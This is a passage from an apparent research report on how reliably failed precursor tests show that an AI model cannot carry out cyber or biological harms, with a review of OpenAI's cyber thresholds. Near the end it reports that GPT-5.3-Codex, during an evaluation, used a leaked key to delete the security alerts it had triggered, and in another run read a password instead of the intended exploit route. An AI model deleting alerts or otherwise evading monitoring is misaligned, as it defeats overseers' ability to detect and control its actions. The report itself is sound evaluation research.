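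If one test is easier than the other, the estimate depends on which one the model passed. For the easier and harder tests compared earlier (*m* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.4 for the easier, *m* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.95 for the harder), passing the easier and failing the harder gives 8%. Failing the easier and passing the harder gives 17%, not far below the prior of 20%, but this result is strange enough that testers should look for a fault before calculating anything.

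### Clean sheets

The milestone method multiplies success rates, so it depends heavily on how the results combine. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (October 2026), Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a record with no success at any milestone a clean sheet. They ask how many attempts an agent could make in actual use before its risk of completing the task exceeded a set limit.

In this model, each attempt at a milestone uses one unit of a budget. If the attempt succeeds, the agent moves to the next milestone. If it fails, the agent goes back to its last checkpoint. With no checkpoints, every failure sends the agent back to the start, like a pianist who has to play four passages in a row without a mistake. With a checkpoint after every milestone, the agent only has to retry the milestone it failed, as if the pianist could record each passage separately.

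Their results assume that every milestone is strictly necessary, so the agent can't skip one or find another route. They also assume that the agent's chance of passing each milestone in deployment is no higher than its success rate there in testing, regardless of what has happened so far or what the agent has learned or remembered. This second assumption fails if the testers' elicitation was weaker than an attacker's, or if the agent improves with practice.

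Their example is the record mentioned earlier, with ten failures at each of four milestones. A model that passes each milestone 8.8% of the time would still have a 2.5% chance of failing all forty runs. At 97.5% confidence, the record is therefore compatible with success rates of up to 8.8% at all four milestones. At that rate, the chance of passing all four in a row is 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600.

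If every failure resets progress, a campaign of *B* attempts has *B* − 3 places where a run of four successes could end. The risk of completion is then at most (*B* − 3)/16,600, which stays within 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation raises this limit to the 185 attempts given earlier. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes at any point in the campaign, so the limit falls to 10 attempts.

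The table gives the number of attempts for which other clean records support the same 1% limit. The reset column uses the simpler formula, so the original record appears there as 169.

| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts, if failures reset progress | Attempts, if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
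| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Whether a failure resets progress depends on the threat task and can't be determined from the test results. A defender who detects a failed intrusion may remove the attacker and close the entry point, but an attacker who works unnoticed or practises on a private copy of the target keeps all progress so far. A developer who is unsure which case applies should use the column for kept progress.

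In the reset column, adding two milestones to the original record takes only 20 more failed runs and increases the permitted number of attempts more than a thousandfold. This gain comes from multiplying small success rates, and it disappears if the successes are dependent.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show this with a counterexample. Suppose some shared factor makes every attempt succeed in a fraction *r* of campaigns, and every attempt fails in the rest. The factor might be a prompt the attacker happens on that brings out abilities the testers never saw. Each of two milestones, tested from a fresh start, has a success rate of *r*. Multiplying gives *r*² for completing both, but the true probability is *r*, because a campaign that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

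The same reasoning applies to the four-milestone record. If each test run had an independent chance *r* of being one of the lucky ones, forty failures are compatible with *r* as high as 8.8%. The risk of completion could then be 8.8% after four attempts, instead of 1% after 185. Showing that the risk was below 1% would take nearly 370 failed runs instead of 40. A problem in the testers' set-up could spoil all forty runs at once, and then testers would learn little from even thousands of runs in that set-up.

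Bishop and Povyakalo proved the general result for safety systems that fail only when all their components fail. If nothing is known about how the component failures are related, *N* component tests without a failure support the same upper bound on the system's failure probability as *N* tests of the whole system without a failure, however many components there are. With 3,000 tests and 95% confidence, the bound is about one failure in 1,000 uses. The same reasoning applies to a chain of milestones, with success at a milestone in place of failure of a component. If the successes could be dependent in any way, forty failed runs at milestones support no tighter a bound on the chance of completing the task than forty failed runs of the complete task.

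### Multi-legged arguments

Safety engineers often support one claim with two or more lines of reasoning, called legs, in the hope that one will hold if another is flawed. The safety case for the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had two legs. Several failed precursor tests form a similar argument, in which each failure supports the claim that the system can't do the threat task.

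Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) explain in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* that two arguments for a claim that each give 90% confidence give 99% together only if they are independent. In one of their examples, each argument has a 10% chance of depending on a false assumption, and leaves 10% doubt even if its assumption is true. A single argument then gives 81% confidence. Adding a second raises this to 89.1% if there is a 1% chance that both assumptions are false, but only to 85.5% if that chance is 5%. If the assumptions are always false together, the second argument adds no confidence.

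They expect assumptions to go wrong together because finding one error suggests that the analysts don't understand the system well. A developer who discovers that faulty agent software lowered a model's scores on hacking exercises should also trust the biology results less, even if different software produced them.

Littlewood and Wright worked through a more detailed case, in which one leg of the argument is a long series of tests without a failure and the other is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. The tests need an oracle, a procedure that decides whether the program responded correctly, and the oracle's designer and the specification's writer may have misunderstood the same requirements. In their example, there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. If the oracle is right even when the specification is wrong, the doubt that remains after both legs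 succeed is 0.022%. If the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is, the remaining doubt is 9.8%, almost 450 times as much.

Less extreme beliefs give a more encouraging result. In another of their examples, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. That is a substantial improvement, though multiplying the doubts would have given 1.4%.

Some of Littlewood and Wright's results look paradoxical. In one, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence in the program from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run makes it more likely that the oracle is missing failures. In another, testing raises confidence from 80% to 99.96%, but a successful proof then lowers it to 96.7%. They accept that real experts may not hold the beliefs needed to produce such results.

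Precursor tests can produce the same effect with ordinary numbers. In the example with a shared cause, the posterior is 1% after three failures. If the developer adds seven more tests of the same kind and the model fails those too, the posterior rises to 2.1%. Only about 35% of unable systems fail all ten, because each has a one-in-ten chance of passing any one test, but the 3% of able systems with the shared cause always fail all ten. Nine failures and one pass would be much stronger evidence of inability, because the pass would rule out the shared cause.

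Testers can include a few exercises that they already know the model can do. If it fails those as well, something is wrong with the set-up. But these controls can't detect every shared cause, because a model whose accomplice supplies the skills it lacks will pass the controls and still fail the other tests.

### Allowing for doubt about independence

Overstating each test's miss rate may not make up for dependence between the tests. In the three-test example, doubling every *m* to 0.2 and assuming independence gives a posterior of about 0.3%, still well below the 1% that the shared cause produces with *m* at 0.1. Littlewood and Povyakalo met engineers who relied on cautious rates in the same way when licensing a protection system. The engineers took cautious failure rates for two programs, one in 10,000 and one in 100, and multiplied them to claim one in a million for the pair. Littlewood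 and Povyakalo object that nobody had shown that caution about each program outweighed optimism about how the two fail together.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend multiplying the doubts about separate legs of an argument only when the legs are independent. They use the confidence given by the stronger leg if the legs may be positively correlated. If the relationship is unknown, they suggest trying several possibilities and looking more closely if the answer changes much.

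They also show how to include doubt about independence itself. Legs with 95% and 90% confidence give 99.5% if they are independent. If an assessor is only 90% confident that they are, the overall figure is 89.5%, because the calculation counts confidence as zero in the cases where independence fails. This seems too harsh, since the stronger leg gives 95% on its own.

Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula for two programs avoids this. If *d* is the doubt that the programs' failures are independent or better, the probability that both fail is at most:

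(1 − *d*) × (product of the two rates) + *d* × (the smaller rate)

The same formula works for three tests if it uses the product of all three miss rates. The table uses *m* = 0.1 for each test, a prior of 20%, and test results that are independent among systems unable to do the harm.

| Doubt about independence (*d*) | Able systems that fail all three, at most | Posterior, at most |
|---|---|---|
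| 0 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 3.3% |

To get an estimate below the 0.1% example threshold from Clymer and colleagues, a developer would have to be about 98% sure that able systems don't tend to fail these tests together. That confidence is hard to justify if the developer ran all three tests with the same software. The estimate in the last row is even higher than the 2.7% that follows from a single failure, because failing all three tests rules out the unable systems that pass at least one, but none of the able systems that fail one.

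Repeated runs of a single test may not be independent either. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive cautious bounds on software reliability that allow for dependence between test results. Safety cases for AI have so far used simpler calculations. Barrett and colleagues, for example, assume that claims are independent when they calculate confidence in a cyber misuse case, and suggest that several diverse sub-arguments might raise that confidence.

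Experts may find it easier to estimate the dependence one test at a time than to give a value for *d*. The developer can ask how many of 100 able systems would fail the first test, then how many of those would fail the second, and so on. In the shared-cause example, the failure rates would be 10%, 35% and 87%. An expert who answers 10% for every test should explain why an able system that has already failed two tests is no more likely than any other able system to fail the third.

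## How overclaimed necessity inflates confidence in inability

Suppose an expert is 90% sure that no system can do the threat task without a particular precursor skill. She adds that if she is wrong, about half of the systems that can do the task would fail the test for that skill. Assume that the test never fails a model that has the skill. A model then fails the test.

The miss rate *m* is zero if the expert is right and 0.5 if she is wrong, so its average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. With a baseline failure rate *c* of 0.9, a prior of 20% falls to about 1.4%. A developer who writes the claim into a safety case as fact uses *m* = 0 and reports a probability of zero.

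A developer who sets *m* to zero, its most likely value, leaves out every case in which a system that can do harm fails the test. Imagine 10,000 cases like this one, each with a different skill and a different system, in which the experts are right 9,000 times. Where they are right, 1,800 systems can do harm and none of those fails. Where they are wrong, 200 can do harm and 100 of those fail. Of the 8,000 systems that can't do harm, 7,200 fail. So 100 of the 7,300 failures are by systems that can do harm, and all 100 come from cases in which the expert was wrong.

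The table shows how the posterior depends on the expert's confidence, if half of capable systems would fail whenever she is wrong.

| Confidence that the skill is strictly necessary | Average *m* | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.0005 | 0.014% |
| 99% | 0.005 | 0.14% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 1.4% |
| 70% | 0.15 | 4.0% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 6.5% |

Few people can tell whether they are 99% or 99.9% sure of something, but the posterior differs tenfold between the two. The table also uses the same prior whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is false, more systems can probably do the task. Using a prior of 30% in that case raises the posterior at 90% confidence from 1.4% to 2.1%.

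More tests of the same skill don't remove this doubt, because if the skill isn't actually necessary, failing any number of them doesn't show that the model can't do harm. After three failed tests the posterior is still about 1.7%, whereas multiplying the likelihood ratios as if the tests were independent would give 0.004%.

### Doubt about the argument itself

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the general version of this point about catastrophic risks. When a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that a reader needs is:

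P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and disaster has a one in a thousand chance if it is. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Even if the report calls the disaster impossible, only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, is zero. The overall chance, P(X), can still be above zero.

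An inability argument based on strict necessity is a case of this kind. Of the 7,300 failures above, 820 (11%) come from cases in which the expert was wrong, and 100 of those 820 systems (12%) are capable. Multiplying 11% by 12% gives the 1.4%. Ord and colleagues consider P(X | not A), which is the 12% here, the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Hardly anyone would put it near 12% for a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. But if people gave an AI model a 20% chance of being capable before the test, a 12% chance remains if the argument is wrong.

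The correction matters mainly when the reported risk is very low. A developer who has already allowed for exceptions and faulty tests might use an *m* of 0.1, which gives a posterior of 2.7%. Adding a 1% chance that the skill is much less necessary, with an *m* of 0.5, raises the posterior only to 2.8%. Doubt about an argument can in principle also lower an estimate, unless it is already zero.

Ord and colleagues use retractions of biomedical papers to estimate how often arguments are flawed. About 6 in 100,000 papers were retracted, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a minimum, because many flawed papers are never retracted. If necessity claims were wrong only that often, the posterior in the example would be between 0.014% and 0.14%. The upper end is already above the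 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. An expert's opinion about a new technology is probably less reliable than a published paper.

Physicists have been much more confident than this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who helped analyse the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. An earlier safety analysis, for the RHIC collider in New York State, put the risk from one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis took around 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would mean a 0.3% chance that it contained a flaw. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but anyone able to observe the Earth would see that it had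 survived, even in a universe where such disasters were common. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula multiplies the chance of a flaw by the chance of disaster given a flaw.

### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues examined how doubts add up in a cyber inability case, using Goemans and colleagues' template. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and judging how much confidence they deserve. The developer first builds a logically complete argument, then looks for objections, then decides whether any remaining doubts are acceptable. Assessors assign probabilities only after this, one to each claim that rests directly on evidence and one to each side-claim, an assumption needed to get from one step to the next. They then combine these probabilities to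 get the confidence in the overall claim.

The fragment, whose details are all hypothetical, concerns new kinds of cyberattack, which developers can't test for in advance. Its overall claim is that the developer would detect such an attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. Three claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more, and the company takes the system offline within one more. Each has a side-claim, for example that a successful shutdown drill is representative of a real emergency. A further side-claim, that the three activities follow each other without delay, brings the number of components to seven.

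Barrett and colleagues gave the three main claims illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Multiplying these by the probabilities for the side-claims, seven figures in all, gave an overall confidence of 0.2. To reach an overall confidence of 95% with the same probability *p* for every component, *p*⁷ must be 0.95, so *p* must be about 99.3%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead of multiplying the probabilities. Dividing 5% doubt equally among seven components allows about 0.7% for each, so each again needs a probability of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard to reach, partly because one component depends on whether executives would switch off the system despite the cost.

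They caution that these figures apply to independent claims that must all hold. Here the claims may well be related, since one team and one budget could be responsible for all three activities. If the seven claims were always false together, 95% confidence in each would be enough. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding up the doubts never understates the total doubt, however the claims are related, so 99.3% is close to the most confidence anyone could need in each claim.

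Both methods also lower the calculated confidence when an argument is split into more claims, so a thorough safety case can look weaker than a careless one. A developer could raise the figure by leaving the necessity claim unstated. Partly for this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, recommend using the numbers mainly to compare arguments. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

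Even 95% confidence in an argument for inability would leave substantial risk. Suppose the system has a 12% chance of being capable if the argument fails, as in the earlier example. The 5% chance of failure then adds 0.6 percentage points to the probability that the system is capable, six times the 0.1% threshold.

### Past claims about what AI needs

Experts have often been sure that a machine would need some broad ability to do a narrow task. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that no chess program would ever beat everyone, because any program that good would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Davis already considered this prediction disproved in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, which he wrote after IBM's Deep Blue had lost its first match to the world champion, Garry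 Kasparov. Deep Blue played superbly, yet it couldn't have said whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It won the rematch in 1997. A tester who agreed with Hofstadter could have given Deep Blue a precursor test of general knowledge, seen it fail every question, and wrongly concluded that it couldn't beat Kasparov.

Davis thinks Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won the first match by stepping back and working out where the program was weak. That ability clearly helped Kasparov, but the program that later beat him didn't need it.

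Translation is a more complicated case. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation, imagined a story in which a child finds his toy box and the narrator adds, "The box was in the pen." Readers know that "pen" means a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work this out. When colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, he replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Bar-Hillel (1962) counted himself among a growing minority who had become quite certain that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

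Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, compared human and machine translations using the errors that experts had marked in an annual competition. In 2022 and 2023, the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the best machine beat the human translation in all three pairs. So Bar-Hillel's prediction was wrong, at least for those languages and texts. But he had claimed both that good translation requires knowledge of the world and that no machine could have this knowledge. The first claim may well be true, since today's models contain a lot of information about boxes and pens. An inability argument can fail in the same way if the skill is necessary but the developer assumes that models will continue to lack it.

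Models still get some sentences of this kind wrong. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, give the example "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses. Bar-Hillel had argued that a machine would need a human editor to match a qualified translator as long as such sentences occurred at all. But Kim and colleagues found at least one marked error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages, depending on the language pair. A machine can therefore be better than human translators overall even if it gets some sentences like Bar-Hillel's wrong.

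The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. If city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", "they" means the councillors. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern claimed that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly would very probably be thinking in the full human sense, which would make thinking near-necessary for passing. They also made a weaker claim, that such a program would be doing something we would say shows thinking in people. They found it "wildly implausible" that a program could get both versions of the councillors example right from statistical patterns in the words.

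No program did much better than chance on Winograd schemas at a 2016 competition, but by November 2019 one had scored 90%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) conclude that solving these puzzles doesn't show an ability to reason with common sense. Davis and his coauthor Leora Morgenstern had helped propose the challenge. Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, correctly warned Davis in a 2011 email that the challenge would lead to clever brute-force techniques without any understanding.

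The most recent surprises are in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), few mathematicians had expected AI models to become so good at Olympiad problems so quickly. Those who tried them soon found that the models could also help produce new results, although success at puzzles with known answers didn't necessarily mean that AI would contribute much to research. By August 2026, Quanta Magazine (2026) had reported a historically significant AI proof that used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

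These events contradicted people's expectations, but they didn't refute a stated claim of strict necessity. Comments by two mathematicians bear more directly on what is necessary. In June 2026, after an AI model had solved a major problem, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) that the models were weak at understanding why they were doing what they were doing. If he is right, a model can solve a major problem without that understanding. In July, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 settled the Jacobian conjecture, a long-open problem in algebra. Kevin Buzzard commented in Fortune (2026) that understanding ultimately means knowing what to ask. Alpöge had spent a decade on calculations of this kind, so he could supply that understanding himself. Testing whether the model alone knew what to ask would have revealed little about what the two could do together.

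### Why famous errors don't give an error rate

People remember these claims because they were wrong, and rarely write about the ones that held up. No one has counted how many necessity claims experts have made. If the three older cases are the only errors among six claims, the error rate is 50% and the posterior in the earlier table is 6.5%. If they are the only errors among 300, the error rate is 1% and the posterior is 0.14%.

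Lists of famous errors also leave out good predictions. The mathematician Terence Tao predicted in 2023 that AI could be a reliable coauthor in mathematical research by 2026, and according to The Decoder, he was right. It's also unclear how to count the errors, since Bar-Hillel may have been right about what translation requires. The older claims concern broad abilities such as general intelligence, whereas developers test narrower skills such as writing an exploit. Claims about narrow skills could be wrong more or less often.

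The retraction figures don't have this problem, because they are a share of all the papers in a database. Developers could collect similar figures by recording every necessity claim, and their confidence in it, before testing begins, then checking later how many claims had failed. Until then, the famous errors are a good reason not to be 100% sure, but they don't help anyone choose between 90% and 99%.

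### Why experts overclaim

One cause is generalising from human experts. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, Bar-Hillel (1954) began by listing what a good translator of novels needs, including a native command of the target language, knowledge of the author's life and culture, and imagination. The list describes good human translators fairly, but it doesn't follow that a machine needs the same things. Similarly, Levesque and colleagues argued that the only sensible explanation of how people answer the councillors question is that they use what they know. They may have been right about people, but the same need not be true of machines.

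Experts also tend to think of too few methods, and someone who knows only one way to do a task easily concludes that there isn't another. Nature describes an AI solution to a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that used a strategy specialists hadn't expected. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared it to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". If specialists can miss a method in a problem they have studied closely, they can also miss one in a threat task that nobody has attempted. Experts may also reject a good method when someone suggests it. When Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine more knowledge, he dismissed the idea as impossible, but it turned out to be a good one.

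Incentives add to the problem. Barrett and colleagues describe a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning, in which people work towards a conclusion they want, and warn that this could lead developers to choose tests that are less likely to reveal a dangerous capability. They also had 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, judge objections to the cyber case. The panel gave a 66% probability that evaluators under pressure would bias their choice of tasks. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which shows only that the model is consistent. It gave five of the other seven objections between 67% and 73%, so it may not have distinguished much between them.

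A developer can also choose the supposedly necessary skill after seeing the results. Suppose there are ten candidate skills, and an able system fails the test for each one 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the developer picks one skill in advance and the model fails that test, a 20% prior that the model is able falls to 2.7%. But if the developer runs all ten tests, 65% of able systems will fail at least one, as will nearly all unable ones. If the developer then builds the argument around one failed test and doesn't mention the others, that failure should lower the 20% prior only to 14%.

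Looking for things that models can't do is a reasonable way to find weaknesses. Zouhar and colleagues accept a sentence into their benchmark only if at least eight of ten machine translations fail, and they warn that the results don't indicate the quality a typical user would get. A developer who chose precursor tests this way would need to give a similar warning.

### Necessities that deserve near-certainty

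Any necessity claim could be wrong, but that is no reason to doubt them all equally. Some necessities are logical or physical, and people can be almost certain of them. Ord and colleagues make a similar point in response to the complaint that their argument would forbid dropping a pencil, because no one can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

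| Claim | Basis | Could an unforeseen method get round it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a Tower of Hanoi stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves | Mathematical proof | No |
| Making a virus requires physical materials and someone or something to handle them | Well-tested science | No |
| Delivering the moves for a tall stack requires being able to write them all out | The way solvers usually work | Yes, a model can write a program |
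| Beating everyone at chess requires general intelligence | The way strong human players think | Yes, a program can search through moves |

The best sign of a firm necessity is that its basis covers every method, including those no one has thought of. A proof about the Tower of Hanoi applies to any solver, while an observation about how people have done a task covers only the methods they used. Firm necessities also tend to concern materials, energy, access or information, which are easier to define than understanding or expertise.

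Having several independent arguments also helps. In an analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider that Ord and colleagues praise, Steven Giddings and Mangano first argue that any such black holes would quickly decay. They then argue that black holes that didn't decay would be unlikely to shed their electric charge. Any black holes made by cosmic rays have been harmless, so those made at the collider could be dangerous only if they lost their charge. Finally, they calculate that stable, uncharged black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The conclusion that the collider is safe fails only if all three arguments fail. An expert who says that a skill is necessary can rarely offer a second argument that would still hold if the first one failed.

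The skills that are certainly necessary for harm are seldom ones that the model itself must have. Someone or something has to handle the virus, but that can be a person the model advises. The developer must therefore also claim that no one else in the system can supply what the model lacks, and that claim is usually much less certain.

Even predictions based on physics can be wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. But a developer with strong grounds for calling a skill necessary loses little by admitting some doubt. If the test is sound and the developer is 99.9% confident that the skill is necessary, the posterior in the earlier example is 0.014%, well below the 0.1% threshold.

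## Checking necessity claims in published cyber and biology evaluations

In November 2025 OpenAI published an unusually direct necessity claim to explain why its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of High, the hacking level below Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI reviewed past incidents in which either route led to severe harm. OpenAI found that every incident had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection.

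OpenAI associates three tests with these skills:

- Professional capture-the-flag challenges, which count as solved if the model succeeds within 12 attempts.
- CVE-Bench, in which the model has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications. OpenAI runs 34 of its challenges and measures success on a single attempt.
- Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The model passes a scenario if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

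OpenAI concluded that excelling on all three is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be considered High.

### What the cyber claim covers

Read literally, that sentence is a rule that no model gets OpenAI's label without passing three tests. The rule can't have exceptions, because OpenAI decides which models get the label. The factual claim is about past incidents. To conclude from it that a model that failed a test can't do the harm, OpenAI also has to assume that AI attackers need the same skills as past attackers, and that any model with those skills passes the tests. If all of that held without exception, the miss rate *m* would be zero.

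Some of the reasons OpenAI gives support the claim better than others. The practice networks have no defenders who might interrupt an attack, so a model that can't get through one will probably struggle against a guarded network. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and a model could be excellent at attacking operating systems but mediocre at attacking websites. OpenAI mentions this limitation as a reason why passing isn't sufficient, but it is also a reason to doubt that passing is necessary.

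A model could also meet the definition of High but fail the range test, because automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws is enough on its own to meet the definition. This would happen if the model did that very well but could not navigate a simulated network. The word "either" created the same problem in the adequacy claim of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues.

Consistency is the least clearly necessary of the three skills. OpenAI measures it on a single attempt because repeated failures can alert defenders, and considers even occasional mistakes incompatible with operations at scale. That is reasonable for an intruder on a live network, but not for an attacker working on a private copy of the software.

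OpenAI doesn't say how many incidents it reviewed. If it reviewed 20 (an assumed figure) and every one required all three skills, the 95% upper limit on the share of such incidents that don't would still be 14%. Also, most past attackers were people working without capable AI.

A model does not get the High label if it falls below any one of the three thresholds, so requiring all three can exclude more able systems than requiring one. If each test alone failed 5% of able systems (also an assumed figure), between 5% and 15% of able systems would fail at least one.

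### Scores and classifications since November 2025

The table shows how OpenAI's models scored on the three tests. The range scores all use the same 15 scenarios, although OpenAI's earlier system cards used fewer.

| Model | Capture-the-flag | CVE-Bench | Ranges passed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below threshold | Below threshold | 60% | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Level with GPT-5.3-Codex | 87%, below threshold | 53% | Below High |
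| GPT-5.3-Codex | Threshold met | 90%, threshold met | 80% | High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Threshold met | Lower than GPT-5.3-Codex, threshold met | 73% | High |
| GPT-5.5 | At the test's ceiling | Slightly above earlier models | 93% | High |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to meet all three thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the High rating as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could no longer rule it out. This is a sensible way to treat a pass on a hoop test.

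No model in the table received the High label while below one of the thresholds. GPT-5.4 Thinking came closest, since it did worse than its predecessor on both CVE-Bench and the ranges, but OpenAI still judged that it met each threshold. OpenAI's rule guarantees this result, so it doesn't support the necessity claim. A reviewer looking for exceptions needs evidence of capability from outside the three tests.

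The table also shows that a model OpenAI cleared can score close to one it can't clear. OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough on CVE-Bench. In the later comparison, it scored 87% against 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. With 34 challenges and three runs of each, the gap is about three runs in 102, which chance could easily produce. The two models also did equally well on the capture-the-flag challenges. They differed clearly only on the ranges, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8.

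GPT-5.2-Codex was therefore a near miss on the test that OpenAI used to clear it, and the result should have lowered the estimate very little. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also reviewed other evidence. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex had solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test run by the security company Irregular, but GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of them either.

OpenAI repeated the "necessary but not sufficient" sentence for four models, the last being GPT-5.4 Thinking, but left it out when describing the tests for GPT-5.5. By then the tests could no longer show that a new model was below High, and the question had become whether new models were Critical.

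### Ruling out Critical

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI came much closer to testing the threat task itself. It ran the same kind of long campaign against hardened software that it later ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 similarly gained partial control in some cases but produced no complete working exploit. Its main weakness was judging which leads deserved a long investigation.

Half of the Critical definition is the ability to develop working exploits for many hardened systems, so this test closely matches that half of the threat task. An able system could still fail the test through bad luck, weak elicitation or too small a budget, but it couldn't do that half of the task without the skill.

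OpenAI argued that GPT-5.5 didn't meet the other half of the definition, which concerns novel attacks, because it performed poorly at finding and exploiting new flaws. This is a separate, weaker necessity claim, since a novel attack may not need a new exploit.

A conclusion of this kind can become outdated within months. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 results in July 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and by 1 September it had concluded that it was. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases this conclusion on exploit benchmarks and on expert-led assessments, in which the model broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. It does not use the three tests from November 2025.

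### Possible exceptions among OpenAI's models

GPT-5.3-Codex provides the clearest exception, though only within a single scenario. The model had to break into a network without setting off too many alarms. It set off enough for the system to block it, but then found a key that someone had left in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and reached the goal. When OpenAI fixed this oversight, the model tried similar tricks and failed. It could therefore complete the original scenario without being able to evade detection, the skill the scenario was meant to test.

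In another scenario, the same model was supposed to notice a fault in a server's encryption but instead read the password from a logging service. After OpenAI closed that route, the model found the encryption fault, so it already had the skill even though its first successful run didn't use it. Without the repeat tests, the two cases would have looked the same. OpenAI describes both shortcuts as realistic, and an attacker who found a similar oversight in a real network could use it instead of the skill being tested.

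CyScenarioBench offers a weaker candidate for a counterexample. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had kept below High, solved one of its challenges, while GPT-5.3-Codex, which met all three of OpenAI's thresholds, solved none. If solving one challenge counted as being able to do the threat task, GPT-5.2 Thinking would be an able system that failed the precursor tests. But one success is weak evidence, and solving a practice scenario is much easier than automating attacks on defended targets. Still, GPT-5.4 Thinking later solved five of the 11 challenges despite doing worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's ranges, so the two sets of simulations evidently measure somewhat different things.

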